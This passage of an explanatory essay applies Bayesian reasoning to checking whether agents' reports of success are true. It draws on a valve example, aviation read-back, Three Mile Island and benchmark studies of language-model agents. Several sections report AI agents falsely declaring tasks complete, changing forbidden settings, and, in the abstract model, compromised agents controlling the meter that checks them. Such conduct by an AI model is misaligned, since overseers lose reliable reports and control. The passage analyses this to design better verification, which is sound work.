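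For example, suppose good agents have a 60% pass rate and bad agents 40%. The observer initially thinks the agent is 50% likely to be good, and accepts any agent they think is at least 60% likely to be good. While the agent shows every pass it can, each pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.84/0.64, or 1.31, so two in a row raise the observer's estimate to 63%. A bad agent has a 41% chance (0.64²) of showing a pass in both of the first two periods, after which the observer accepts it permanently. Bird and Frug show that more elaborate strategies can bring the long-run acceptance rate close to the highest that a rational observer would allow. In this example, the observer would then accept every good agent and almost two-thirds of bad ones.

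The observer in this model knows the agent's strategy and updates on it correctly, but the record lacks the information they need. This can happen even when the agent doesn't know the facts in advance. In another version, a bureaucrat wants to stop a politician from learning which of two reforms is right, and neither of them knows at the start. If each signal is right 60% of the time, the bureaucrat can reveal one signal from each pair at random for seven periods, and after that will know enough to block all further learning. The politician's belief in either reform then stays below 95% forever.

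Bird and Frug also prove a general result they call a manipulation-proof law of large numbers. If the report frequencies an agent can produce in one state never overlap with those it can produce in another, the observer eventually learns the state. The inspector could therefore solve the problem by choosing at random which of the two jobs to look at. A good contractor would then show passes 60% of the time and a bad one 40%, so the inspector could tell them apart after enough inspections. But the agent's type in this model never changes, so the observer can't use even a long record to foresee that an agent will become compromised later.

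### Updating with limited trust

An observer who has arrived at a figure for trust still has to combine it with the report. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, derive a rule for doing so. Somebody tells the observer how a source works by giving a table, σ, of the probability of each signal in each state of the world. The observer trusts this table only to a degree τ, and otherwise expects the signals to follow a different table, ρ. They then apply Bayes' rule using the weighted average of the two:

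P(signal | state) = τ × σ(signal | state) + (1 − τ) × ρ(signal | state)

Noor and Yang start from a set of conditions that together characterise ordinary Bayesian updating. They show that an observer who satisfies all of them except homogeneity must behave as if using this rule. Homogeneity requires that only the ratios between a signal's probabilities in different states matter, so making the signal ten times rarer in every state does not change the update.

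They illustrate this with a text message asking for money. Suppose a family member would send one with probability 0.5 if they were in need and 0.05 if they weren't, while for an acquaintance the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.005 (the numbers are invented). Someone who trusted both messages completely would give each a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of real need. If there is a 1% chance that the message comes from a scammer who would ask for money regardless, the ratio is 8.5 for the family member and only 4 for the acquaintance. The acquaintance's ratio falls further because a genuine request from them is so unlikely that a scam becomes a serious alternative.

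One of Noor and Yang's examples is a sender who gives the same signal in every state, in order to persuade people who take reports at face value. This is exactly how a compromised agent reports. If the observer's alternative theory is such a sender, the likelihood ratio of a report that the valve is closed is

1 / (0.05τ + 1 − τ)

which increases with τ. Noor and Yang also prove that, whenever the alternative theory is uninformative, the observer's belief ends up somewhere between the prior and the belief that complete trust would have produced. More trust brings it closer to the latter, whether or not the report is true.

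For the valve, putting τ = 0.9 into this formula gives a ratio of 6.9, far above the 2.57 calculated earlier. The formula uses the same trust whether the valve is open or closed, which would be right if compromised agents closed it as often as honest ones, but in the example they never close it. Compromised agents did 100 of the 280 jobs that left the valve open, so trust in the agent, given an open valve, is only 0.64. Using 0.64 in the formula gives 2.57 again. Observers judging a report of success should therefore ask how far they would trust the agent if the job had failed, which may be much less than they trust it in general.

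### A false report in a simulated settlement

*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tests the effect of trust directly in a simulated mining settlement. The settlement's five inhabitants are controlled by fixed rules and carry out duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. They act on their own beliefs, but a separate ledger checks every attempted action against the actual state of the simulated world and accepts or rejects it.

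An outside source, called the oracle, can pass claims to the inhabitants, and the experimenters set how much the inhabitants trust it. The experiment had 21 runs, three in each of seven arms, and each run covered a simulated week. One arm had no oracle, and three had an oracle that delivered no planted falsehood. In the other three, every inhabitant received the same false claim at the same moment. It described ore that had never existed, in a form that would prompt an inhabitant to go and haul it.

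| Inhabitants' attitude to the oracle | What happened to the claim | Futile acts in the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | All five believed it | 961, 837, 877 |
| No filter on what the oracle says | All five believed it | 884, 992, 897 |
| Distrusting | All five rejected it | 0, 0, 0 |

The ledger rejected all 5,455 of the resulting attempts. Marsden and colleagues could trace all but seven of them, step by step, back to the false claim. Moderate trust gave no more protection than having no filter. The inhabitants stored the claim with a weight of 0.6 in one case and 0.8 in the other, but their rules for choosing actions ignored the weight, so any positive trust had the same effect.

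The figure of about 900 futile acts reflects how these inhabitants work more than the effect of trust in general. They cannot learn from a rejection, so they would keep trying to haul the missing ore all week. In another experiment, an inhabitant's own mistaken guess led to an average of 828 rejected attempts. When Marsden and colleagues replaced the inhabitants' rules with a language model and had them compete for a resource that was already reserved, the model tried one to three times per run, while the original inhabitants tried about 41 times. A listener that could learn from rejections might have abandoned the false claim after a few attempts.

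The direction of the result is still informative. The same falsehood did more damage where the listeners trusted its source, and the ledger kept it out of the accepted record without relying on anyone's trust. But an independent check can only help observers who use it, and the inhabitants stayed wrong all week because none of them used the ledger's rejections to correct their beliefs.

### Whether distrust protects

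The distrusting inhabitants escaped all of this. One could object that if low trust protected them, an observer could protect themselves from a compromised agent by trusting it less.

Low trust does reduce false confirmation, but it does this by giving less weight to everything the agent says, including what is true. An observer who sets t at 0.5 but has an honest agent will give its reports of success only a 44% probability of being true, although 98.8% of them are correct. The settlement experiment could not measure this drawback because distrustful inhabitants had no true claims to reject. In the arms without the planted claim, the trusting and distrusting inhabitants consulted the oracle 266 times and never received a usable claim, true or false.

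Another experiment by Marsden and colleagues shows what can be lost by refusing all testimony. A tribunal in the settlement had to explain why mine faces had collapsed after saboteurs cut their supports at night. When the tribunal could not read the physical evidence and nobody had seen the saboteurs, consulting the inhabitants' beliefs led it to a false attribution in 60 of 102 cases. Without access to those beliefs, it left all 102 unexplained but blamed nobody falsely, so ignoring testimony looked like the better policy.

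The experimenters then gave one inhabitant an accurate first-hand memory of each sabotage where they could. The tribunal that consulted beliefs correctly named the saboteur in 16 of 107 cases, up from none, and its false attributions fell from 65 to 55. The tribunal that ignored beliefs still named nobody. Because the experimenters guaranteed that the added memories were true, this doesn't show how often real witnesses help. But a tribunal that rejects all testimony will miss the useful testimony.

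Distrust also leaves the observer without an answer. In the settlement, the inhabitants only had to disbelieve the claim about ore, because the ore didn't exist and doing nothing was the right response. The person responsible for the valve, however, needs to know whether it is open. If they ignore the agent's report, they are left with their prior of 0.72. If they become certain that the agent is compromised, they can conclude that the valve is open, but only because the example assumes that compromised agents never close it. In the earlier variant, where compromised agents close the valve half the time, the same certainty leaves the observer with a 50% probability that it is open.

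### What trust is good for

An accurate estimate of trust helps with decisions that cover many jobs, such as which agents to hire and how much to check their reports. Hiring from a group with fewer compromised members reduces the number of false reports. About one report of success in eight is false at t = 0.90, compared with about one in 41 at t = 0.99, so an observer with limited time should generally spend more of it checking the less trusted agent. A valve that could flood a building may still justify a check, whoever closed it.

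When the observer does check, the result has to come from a source the agent can't influence, and the observer has to be willing to change their mind because of it. An observer who trusts the agent very highly may keep believing its report even after the flow meter shows that water is still moving.

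## Deciding what to read back

An observer who decides to check the valve still has to choose what to look at. People use "confirmed" for several different things, some of which would look the same whether the valve was open or closed.

| What the observer gets | What it establishes | A failure it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An acknowledgement: "Roger" | The agent received a message | The agent misheard which valve to close |
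| The instruction repeated: "Close valve 12" | The agent heard the instruction correctly | The agent never closes the valve, or the observer named the wrong one |
| A completed command: the panel shows that the "close" signal went out | The control system issued the command | The valve jams |
| A reading of the changed part: a sensor on the valve shows it shut | The valve moved | Water gets through a bypass pipe |
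| A reading of the wanted result: a meter shows no flow | The water has stopped | The water starts again an hour later |

In the valve example, both honest and compromised agents would say "Roger" and repeat the instruction correctly, so neither response changes the observer's prior of 0.72. The table runs roughly from weak evidence to strong, but the flow meter does not make the valve sensor redundant. If a pump upstream has stopped, the meter will show no flow even though the valve is open, and only the sensor would reveal the problem.

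### Spoken read-back in aviation

In the older, aviation sense of "read-back", the pilot repeats the controller's instruction aloud and the controller listens for mistakes, which can be serious. *SCOPE* (2026), which presents a language-model system for monitoring such exchanges, describes a controller who told flight CCA 118 to turn right to a heading of 330 degrees. The pilot repeated "turn right 30", a heading 60 degrees away, and gave the flight number as 1118. If the pilot had said only "Roger", the controller would have had no chance to notice either mistake.

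Pilots rarely repeat an instruction wrongly. Cardosi (1993), in *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, studied 47 hours of recordings from eight American control centres. She found 27 errors in 3,576 instructions, a rate of 0.76%, and controllers missed three of the errors. Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control*, studied ten hours of recordings from 2016. They found nine errors in 1,169 instructions, nearly the same rate, and controllers missed two. Together, the studies suggest that controllers miss an error in about one instruction in 950, although five missed errors are too few for a precise estimate.

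The rate also depends on what counts as an error. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot*, found errors in about 4% of pilots' responses and omissions in a further 67.4%. They broke each message down into individual words and digits, which probably explains part of the difference from Cardosi's figure. Their recordings also came only from periods of heavy traffic.

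Controllers sometimes catch fewer mistakes than the first two studies suggest. Cardosi cites a study of approach control in which they corrected only half of the errors. In her own recordings, 29 replies used a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and only 39% of these mismatches led to a correction. A controller could therefore hear the right instruction repeated by the wrong aircraft.

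Even a correct read-back does not show what the aircraft then did. The most common instruction in the Kansas City recordings was to change radio frequency, and a pilot can repeat a frequency correctly and then misdial it or forget to change. If the controller gives the wrong frequency, the pilot will repeat the mistake. Lennertz and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of lost radio contact at the same centre, which attributed 14% of cases to a wrong frequency from the controller and 13% to pilot errors such as misdialling, misunderstanding or forgetting. Of these causes, a spoken read-back could have caught only the misunderstandings.

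The next controller gets better evidence, because the pilot calls in after changing frequency and the controller hears the call only if the pilot has tuned to the right one. A text-message system that the American aviation authority planned to introduce can remove this check, because a pilot can acknowledge the instruction electronically and then change frequency without calling in. Some people feared that this would cause more aircraft to lose contact. These silent transfers have worked for years in parts of New Zealand, Australian and Canadian airspace, so the extra risk may be small. But a controller who does not hear from the pilot may not discover a missed change until they try to reach the aircraft.

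### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to a reactor's steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and water kept escaping.

A light on the control panel showed that the control system had cut the power holding the valve open, which should have made it close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But once the power was cut, the light would have looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open, so its likelihood ratio for those two possibilities was 1. The light could have revealed only a failure to cut the power.

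The relief valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the cooling system lost about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of its capacity, through the valve and a drainage line the operators were using.

Of the several other readings related to the valve, the most direct was the temperature of the pipe that carried water away from it. One emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of about 230°F and told investigators that he had attributed them to heat left over from when the valve first opened. The operators were also used to a hot pipe, because a slightly leaking valve had sometimes kept it just above 200°F. A reading slightly above the threshold was therefore weak evidence that the valve was stuck open. A reading of 285°F should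 have worried them more, since it was far above the earlier temperatures Zewe described, and leftover heat should have faded with time.

Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor's containment building. Four minutes later, pressure burst a disc on the tank that collected water from the valve. Temperature and pressure in the building also rose. These signs didn't depend on the signal sent to the valve, and together they were strong evidence of a leak. But more than 100 alarms sounded in the early stages of the accident, and some important indicators were on the back of the control panel.

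The operators were also reading the wrong result. They normally judged how much water the cooling system held by the level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the system's pressure. During this leak, the level rose while the system lost water, because steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the tank. The operators took the rise to mean that the system had plenty of water and cut the emergency water supply from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was later uncovered.

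Reading the changed part misled the operators in another way. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency pumps for the steam generators were running, but a closed valve on each of the two supply lines blocked the water. The operators discovered this after eight minutes, and the delay had no significant effect on the outcome. A reading of the flow into the steam generators would have revealed the blockage, which the pump reading could not show.

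### Writing the success condition

The observer should base the success condition on what they need the job to achieve. "The valve is closed" is enough if only the valve matters. If someone is about to cut the pipe, the condition should be that no water can reach the cut, which also covers leaks and bypass pipes.

In software, the condition has to list every effect that the agent should produce. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested language-model agents on two simulated office tasks with deliberately unreliable tools. In one task, the agent has to record an invoice in a database. The condition they give has three parts, all of which must hold:

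- a row for the invoice exists
- the invoice number in the row matches the instruction
- the amount in the row matches the instruction

Suppose the agent has to record invoice 1042 for $950, and a fault interrupts the database after it creates the row but before it fills in the correct amount. The row now shows an amount of $0. Checking only that the row exists would miss this error, but checking the amount as well would catch it.

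How much this matters depends on how the jobs fail. Suppose that out of 100 jobs, 80 succeed, 15 leave a row with the wrong amount and 5 leave no row. Checking only that a row exists would pass 15 of the 20 failures, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and raises the observer's confidence that a job succeeded from 80% to 84%. The three-part check would catch all 20 failures.

The three-part condition still omits the task's requirements that the agent create a corresponding record and mark it RECORDED. The other task requires the agent to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, but the stated condition covers only the account, so the condition could be met even if the customer received three messages.

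Duplicate messages are a concern because an agent may repeat an action when it gets no reply. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues had some agents check the state of the system before retrying. At the highest fault rate, these agents succeeded in all 25 runs of the customer task but repeated at least one action in 5 of them, so the success measure evidently allowed repetitions. A check for exactly one message has to count the messages, because confirming that one exists doesn't rule out a second.

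Their procedure also has a gap that no success condition could fix. It checks the system's state only when the tool's response is ambiguous, and accepts a reported success without checking. Yet they note that a tool may report success after producing only some of the intended effects. The invoice with the wrong amount could therefore pass without anyone reading the row. To catch it, the observer has to read the row after a reported success as well.

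Checking individual steps is not enough either, since the robot-arm agents described earlier made false declarations about as often with feedback on each grasp and placement as without it. A job with several parts can also fail when most of it is done. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to repair faults in running applications, such as an online shop. On tasks with more than one fault, agents made only part of the reference repair in 595 trials. They declared the job complete in 549 of these trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

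#### What must stay the same

An agent can achieve the intended result by damaging something else. Deleting the jobs in an overloaded queue will clear it, and the service may look healthy again, but the work is lost. Fu and colleagues therefore also checked that protected data was intact and that the agent had changed only permitted settings. In 448 of the failed trials, the agent had changed a forbidden setting. They had a usable record for 439 of these, and in 261 of those the setting belonged to a different subsystem from the fault.

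Such a condition requires a reading from before the agent starts, because the observer can't otherwise tell what has changed. In the invoice example, a copy of the database taken beforehand would show whether the agent had altered another customer's invoice. Fu and colleagues also set their limits for response times and error rates in advance, using measurements of each application while it was healthy, which kept them from adjusting the limits to suit the results.

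They then confirmed that the checks for all 20 tasks passed a scripted correct repair and failed an agent that did nothing. The same test would not expose the weak invoice check, because a correct row would pass it and an untouched database would fail it. The observer also needs to try plausible partial failures, such as a row with the wrong amount. Fu and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by having other agents try to cheat the checks.

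### When to read

Some databases keep several copies of their data and take time to update them all, so a reading taken immediately after a successful change may return the old value. For this reason, the check used by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues can return true, false or unknown. If the result is unknown, the procedure waits before checking again.

An observer who treats "unknown" as "false" may have the agent do the job twice. The same can happen if a tool completes an action but its reply gets lost. In the simulations with the highest fault rate, agents that retried without checking repeated an action in 72% of runs of the customer task and 76% of runs of the invoice task. Agents that checked first repeated an action in 20% of runs of each task. These results come from only 25 runs per setting, in a simulator whose faults the researchers chose.

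In a separate comparison on the customer task, agents that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs. Agents that checked and then retried if necessary succeeded in 72%, and agents that retried without checking succeeded in 58%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from checking.

A system may also need time to recover after a correct repair. In *Incident-Arena*, agents took every action in the reference solution in 1,638 trials but still failed 672 of them. In 340 of those failures, the only problem was that the service had not recovered. Sometimes the agent had declared success while a backlog was still clearing or a restart was in progress. More often, the original fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that waiting would not fix.

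Giving the agent more time to wait may not help, because it may use the time to change something else. Among trials with the full repair, agents that declared completion within two minutes passed 71.7% of the time, compared with 18.6% for those that took ten minutes or more. Harder tasks might explain some of the difference, but Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern within 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data to compare. It is safer for the observer to take readings after the agent has stopped. Fu and colleagues shut down the agent before taking their final measurements, which they started at the beginning of a new traffic cycle so that the agent could not influence the timing.

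### How long the result must hold

A correct reading can still mislead if the result doesn't last. To test this, Fu and colleagues modified one of their tasks so that an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second. The agent could not reach this process, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had made a test write to the database that succeeded before the fault returned. All 11 runs failed the later outcome checks. In all 17 runs of the original task, the agent repaired the fault and correctly reported doing so.

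Fu and colleagues treat the result as evidence about their checks, not about how often agents report falsely. The agents had run a real test, but at a moment when it could pass even though the repair would not last.

The value of such a test depends on how long the agent waits. Suppose that a fault returns every T seconds and the agent repairs it at a random point in that cycle, then tests the repair d seconds later. If d is less than T, the fault will still be absent with probability 1 − d/T. A lasting repair would always pass, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is

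1 / (1 − d/T)

If the fault returns every second, a pass after 0.2 seconds has a ratio of only 1.25, and a pass after half a second has a ratio of 2. A temporary repair can't pass a test after a full second, so a pass then would rule out this cause of failure.

Many faults do not return on a schedule. If something undoes the result at random, on average once every m hours, the result has a probability of e^(−w/m) of lasting for w hours. A result that nothing will undo is certain to last, so the likelihood ratio after w hours without a failure is

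e^(w/m)

If a fault returns about once an hour, three minutes of good readings give a likelihood ratio of 1.05, which is almost no evidence that the fault is gone. Three hours give a ratio of about 20. If a fault returns every m hours on average, reaching a ratio of L takes m × ln(L) hours, so matching the flow meter's ratio of 47.5 would take nearly four hours for the hourly fault.

The final measurements in *Incident-Arena* lasted 180 seconds, which was long enough for a fault that returned every second but would have been far too short for one that returned overnight. Fu and colleagues therefore also restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again, which can reveal a temporary repair without a long wait. In 782 of the failed trials, a repair was in place when the agent declared completion but did not survive a restart or the next trigger.

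The observer should take the first reading after the change has had time to take effect and the agent has stopped acting. The result should then hold for at least one full cycle of anything known to undo it, or for m × ln(L) hours if whatever undoes it happens at random. If that would take too long, the observer can trigger that event deliberately where it is safe.

The result also has to last for as long as anyone relies on it. If a plumber is going to cut the pipe at noon, a meter reading from nine o'clock is too old. The observer needs a reading just before the plumber starts, and the valve has to stay closed until the pipe is repaired.

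## How an independent reading changes the belief

Suppose the agent reports that the valve is closed, and the observer then reads the flow meter. The report has already raised the observer's belief from 0.72 to 0.869, or odds of 6.6 to 1.

Write H for "the valve is closed", R for the agent's report of success and M for a meter reading of "closed". Applying Bayes' rule to the report and then to the reading gives:

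**odds after both = prior odds × P(R | H) / P(R | not-H) × P(M | H, R) / P(M | not-H, R)**

If the reading depends only on the valve, the report doesn't change how probable the reading is. R then drops out of the last factor, which becomes 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. For a reading of "open", the factor is 0.05/0.98, or 0.051.

- "closed": 6.6 × 47.5 = 314, so the odds are 314 to 1 and the belief is 0.997
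- "open": 6.6 × 0.051 = 0.34, so the odds are about 1 to 3 and the belief is 0.252

The same result appears if one counts jobs. Of 1,000 jobs, 829 end in a report of success, and the meter sorts them like this:

| The meter reads | Valve closed | Valve open | Belief that it is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "closed" | 684 | 2.2 | 0.997 |
| "open" | 36 | 106.8 | 0.252 |

The meter exposes about 107 of the 109 false reports. In the other two cases, it raises the observer's confidence that an open valve is closed to 99.7%.

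Most of the observer's confidence after a "closed" reading comes from the meter, which alone would have raised the belief from 0.72 to 0.992. The report adds only half a percentage point. A false report still does some harm after an "open" reading, because it leaves the belief at 0.252 instead of the 0.116 that the reading alone would have produced.

The meter can be inaccurate and still be independent. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* treats a source as independent if other sources' reports do not affect what it reports, even if it is sometimes wrong. The flow meter misreads 5% of closed valves and 2% of open ones. The calculation above already accounts for those errors, but not for an agent that can change the reading.

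### When the agent can reach the meter

The control probability, c, is the probability that an agent, if compromised, can control what the meter shows. A stuck relay cannot affect the meter, but a saboteur with access to the plant's control network might be able to. If half the compromised agents were stuck relays and the other half were saboteurs who could control the meter, c would be 0.5.

A compromised agent that controls the meter will make it read "closed". Otherwise the meter works normally and wrongly reads "closed" for 2% of open valves. The belief after a report of success and a "closed" reading is therefore:

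**0.684 / (0.684 + 0.00018 + 0.1 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.02])**

Each term is the probability of one way in which the observer could get both the report and the reading.

| What happened | Report alone | With "closed" reading, c = 0 | With "closed" reading, c = 0.5 | With "closed" reading, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent, valve closed | 0.72 | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.684 |
| Honest agent, valve open | 0.009 | 0.00018 | 0.00018 | 0.00018 |
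| Compromised agent, valve open | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.051 | 0.1 |
| **Belief that the valve is closed** | **0.869** | **0.997** | **0.930** | **0.872** |

Only the third row changes with c. When c is 0, the meter rules out 98% of the cases in which a compromised agent left the valve open. When c is 1, it rules out none of them, because a compromised agent produces a "closed" reading even when the valve is open.

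At c = 1, where every compromised agent can control the meter, the belief is slightly higher than after the report alone because the meter still catches honest mistakes. Even a perfect meter would raise the belief only to 0.72/0.82, or 0.878, the same figure as if honest agents never mistook a failure for a success.

A small amount of control does a lot of damage. Compromised agents account for 0.1/0.109, or 92%, of the false reports in the example, so the probability of a "closed" reading after a false report is 0.02 + 0.9c. The likelihood ratio of the reading, given the report, is

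**0.95 / (0.02 + 0.9c)**

At c = 0.02 this is 25, about half its original value. At c = 0.1 it is 8.6, and eliminating the meter's false positives would raise it only to 10.4. An observer with a meter this good should usually put further effort into keeping the agent away from the meter and testing whether that has worked.

An observer who wrongly assumes that c is 0 can be worse off than one with no meter. If c is really 1, every false report from a compromised agent comes with a "closed" reading. The observer will then be 99.7% sure that the report is true, compared with 86.9% after the report alone.

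What an "open" reading means also depends on c. At c = 1, a compromised agent would never let the meter read "open", so the observer can infer that the agent is honest. The observer's belief that the valve is closed is then 0.80, because an honest agent that reports success is more likely to have closed the valve than the meter is to be right. The observer learns of a compromised agent's failure only if the meter reads "open", which happens with probability 0.98 × (1 − c).

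#### Asking the same source twice

A second report from the same source can sometimes be stronger evidence than a report from a new one. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, compare two positive results from one instrument with one positive result from each of two instruments. Their model is the one described earlier: r is the probability that an instrument is reliable, and a is the probability that an unreliable one gives a positive result. Two instruments give more support only if

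2 × (1 − a) × (1 − r) < 1

Suppose r is 0.3 and a is 0.1. Two positive results from one instrument then have a combined likelihood ratio of 44 for the fact they report, while one positive result from each of two instruments gives a combined ratio of only 28. An unreliable instrument would rarely give a positive result twice, so the repetition is good evidence that the instrument works.

This advantage disappears for a source that reports success whatever happens. Setting a to 1 makes the left side of the inequality 0, so the second instrument is always better. With r still at 0.3, one positive result has a ratio of 1.43. Repeating the test with the same instrument doesn't change that ratio, but a positive result from a second instrument raises it to 2.04.

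If an agent controls the meter, the meter's reading is effectively a second report from the agent. The observer sees two devices, but both will show success if the agent is compromised.

### When trust outweighs the meter

Even a meter that the agent can't reach may not change the observer's mind. At a trust of 0.99, a report of success raises the belief that the valve is closed to 0.975, or odds of 39.8 to 1. An "open" reading divides those odds by 0.98/0.05, or 19.6. That leaves odds of about 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67, so the observer still thinks the valve is closed.

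This is the right conclusion if the numbers are accurate. In 10,000 such jobs, the agents would report success 8,119 times, and the meter would then read "open" 591 times. The valve would be closed in 396 of those cases and open in 195. Compromised agents are so rare in this example that most of the "open" readings are meter errors.

The reading still raises the probability that the valve is open from 2.5% to 33%, which may be enough to justify sending someone to look.

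For an "open" reading to convince the observer that the valve is open, the meter needs to misread closed valves less often. If it read "open" for only 0.1% of closed valves instead of 5%, an "open" reading would divide the odds that the valve is closed by 980 and bring the observer's belief that it is closed down to 0.04. Reducing the meter's other error, reading "closed" when the valve is open, would hardly help, because eliminating it would raise the divisor only from 19.6 to 20.

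| Trust (t) | Odds after the report | Belief after "open", 5% of closed valves missed | Belief after "open", 0.1% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.6 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| 0.99 | 39.8 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 1.00 | 80 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

With the original meter, the observer's belief stays above one half whenever trust is higher than about 0.97. An observer who was also certain that honest agents never make mistakes would have infinite odds after the report, and no reading could change them.

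High trust therefore has a second cost: it raises the standard that the meter has to meet to correct a false report.

### The conditions for defeating a false report

An independent reading defeats a false report when three conditions hold:

1. **The reading discriminates.** The meter reads "open" much more often when the valve is open than when it is closed.
2. **The agent cannot reach the reading.** The control probability is zero or close to it.
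3. **The reading outweighs the odds that trust has built.** The probability of an "open" reading from an open valve, divided by its probability from a closed one, exceeds the odds after the report.

The original valve example meets all three, because 19.6 is greater than 6.6. At a trust of 0.99, the reading no longer outweighs the odds, so the observer needs a better meter or another reading whose errors are independent of the first's.

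Two recent studies of language-model agents offer some evidence on whether checking the actual state reduces false claims in practice. Neither measures how strongly an observer believes a claim, so they bear on the idea less directly than the arithmetic does.

### Customers who can look at their phones

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests and another language model plays the customer. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can use tools, so the customer learns about the system only from what the agent says. In the telecom tasks, the customer has a simulated phone and can check its signal, change its settings or restart it.

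In one telecom task, a customer's phone has no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent asks the customer to turn off airplane mode. The customer then checks the status bar and tells the agent there is still no signal, so the agent moves on to the SIM card. If the customer had been unable to see the phone, the agent might have declared the problem solved after the first fix. The customer's instructions are to consider the issue resolved only when the status bar shows a signal.

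*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* analyses 9,876 conversations from this benchmark, covering eight families of models. False successes made up 3% of the failures in telecom, compared with 45% in airline and 48% in retail. (The paper's introduction gives a wider range, 44–52%, for the airline and retail tasks.)

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
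| Failures | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| False successes as a share of failures | 45% | 48% | 3% |
| Tools available to the customer | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Conversations in which a customer error ruled out success | 13% | 12% | 6% |

If agents claimed completion after every success, a claim would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 in airline and retail and about 29 in telecom. The ratios would be lower if agents sometimes succeeded without saying so. On these figures, a claim of completion is much stronger evidence of success in telecom than in airline or retail.

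The 3% telecom rate comes from only 15 false successes, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. If the conversations are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 2% to 6%. The harder problem is that telecom differs from the other domains in several ways besides being the only one in which the customer can check. The paper therefore treats the result as a hypothesis and makes no causal claim.

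One difference between the domains is how the benchmark scores their tasks. A telecom task succeeds if the phone and account end up in the required state. Airline and retail tasks can also fail because the agent left out some information or got one detail of a booking wrong. The paper labels a failed conversation a false success if the agent's last message contains phrases such as "has been processed" and no admission of failure. An agent that cancelled the right order but refunded the wrong card could therefore get this label for truthfully saying it had cancelled the order. A human reviewer agreed with 92 of 100 false-success labels, so the wording rules seem to classify messages well, but the domains are still scored differently.

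The simulated customers also make mistakes. If a customer asks for the wrong thing and the agent does it, the agent may fail the task while accurately reporting what it did. Barres and colleagues found that errors serious enough to prevent success were about twice as common in airline and retail conversations as in telecom ones. But those conversations also fail about twice as often, so such errors could account for roughly half the failures in every domain, and their frequency alone doesn't explain the gap. The error rates come from an older model and only 50 to 100 conversations per domain, so they may not apply to the later study.

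The agents' instructions also differ. In telecom, an agent that has requested payment of a bill must check that the bill's status has changed to "paid" before telling the customer so. The airline and retail instructions require agents to get the customer's agreement before changing anything, but have no similar rule for checking afterwards. Instructions like the telecom one could explain some of the telecom agents' honesty.

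The telecom customer is also only a partly independent observer. The simulated customer may use a tool only when the agent asks, so the agent partly controls when the customer checks the phone. The agent has less control over the readings, which are determined by the phone's simulated state. Some repairs also display the new status bar automatically.

Barres and colleagues' benchmark includes a mode that could separate some of these explanations. The agent receives a written description of the problem and operates the phone itself, with no customer. Researchers could ask agents in both modes for a final report on the same telecom tasks. If false successes were much more common without the customer, the customer's ability to check would be a more plausible explanation. The comparison would need care, because working through a customer lowered success rates by 18 percentage points for one model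 and 25 for another.

The check in the telecom result also comes earlier than the one in the valve example. The customer reads the phone during the conversation, and the agent hears the reading before making its final claim. The low rate therefore suggests that checking can prevent false reports, whereas the flow meter corrects the observer after a false report has arrived.

The paper's other benchmark, AppWorld, has no customer who can object. Agents claimed success in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed attempts where they gave an explicit verdict, which is the 75.8% mentioned earlier. This figure covers two agent designs that sometimes admit failure. Two other designs claimed success in all 2,602 of their verdicts, which is how a compromised agent behaves. All the AppWorld agents used older models such as GPT-4o, so the difference from the airline and retail rates may reflect the models as much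 as the tasks.

#### Judges that read the conversation

The same paper tested a cheaper check, in which five language models read the record of each conversation and judged whether the agent had completed the task. They saw both what the agent wrote and the results its tools returned, so the agent's words could influence their verdicts.

The judges were poor at spotting false successes. The paper measures this by the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best score was from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0.64 when it judged without the agent's closing message and 0.58 with it.

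In its best setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, which included 13% of the false successes and about 8% of the real ones. A real success was therefore only 1.06 times as likely as a false one to go unflagged. The corresponding ratio for a "closed" reading is 1.03 when every compromised agent controls the meter.

The agent's closing words only partly explain the judges' poor performance. Removing them helped four of the judges and slightly hurt the fifth. A simple statistical classifier, trained on labelled conversations, caught 72% of false successes when it flagged 10% of conversations, so the records did contain useful evidence. But the classifier also relies on how the agent writes, so it might miss false successes from an agent that wrote differently, a weakness that reading the database would not have.

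### Agents that can check their tools

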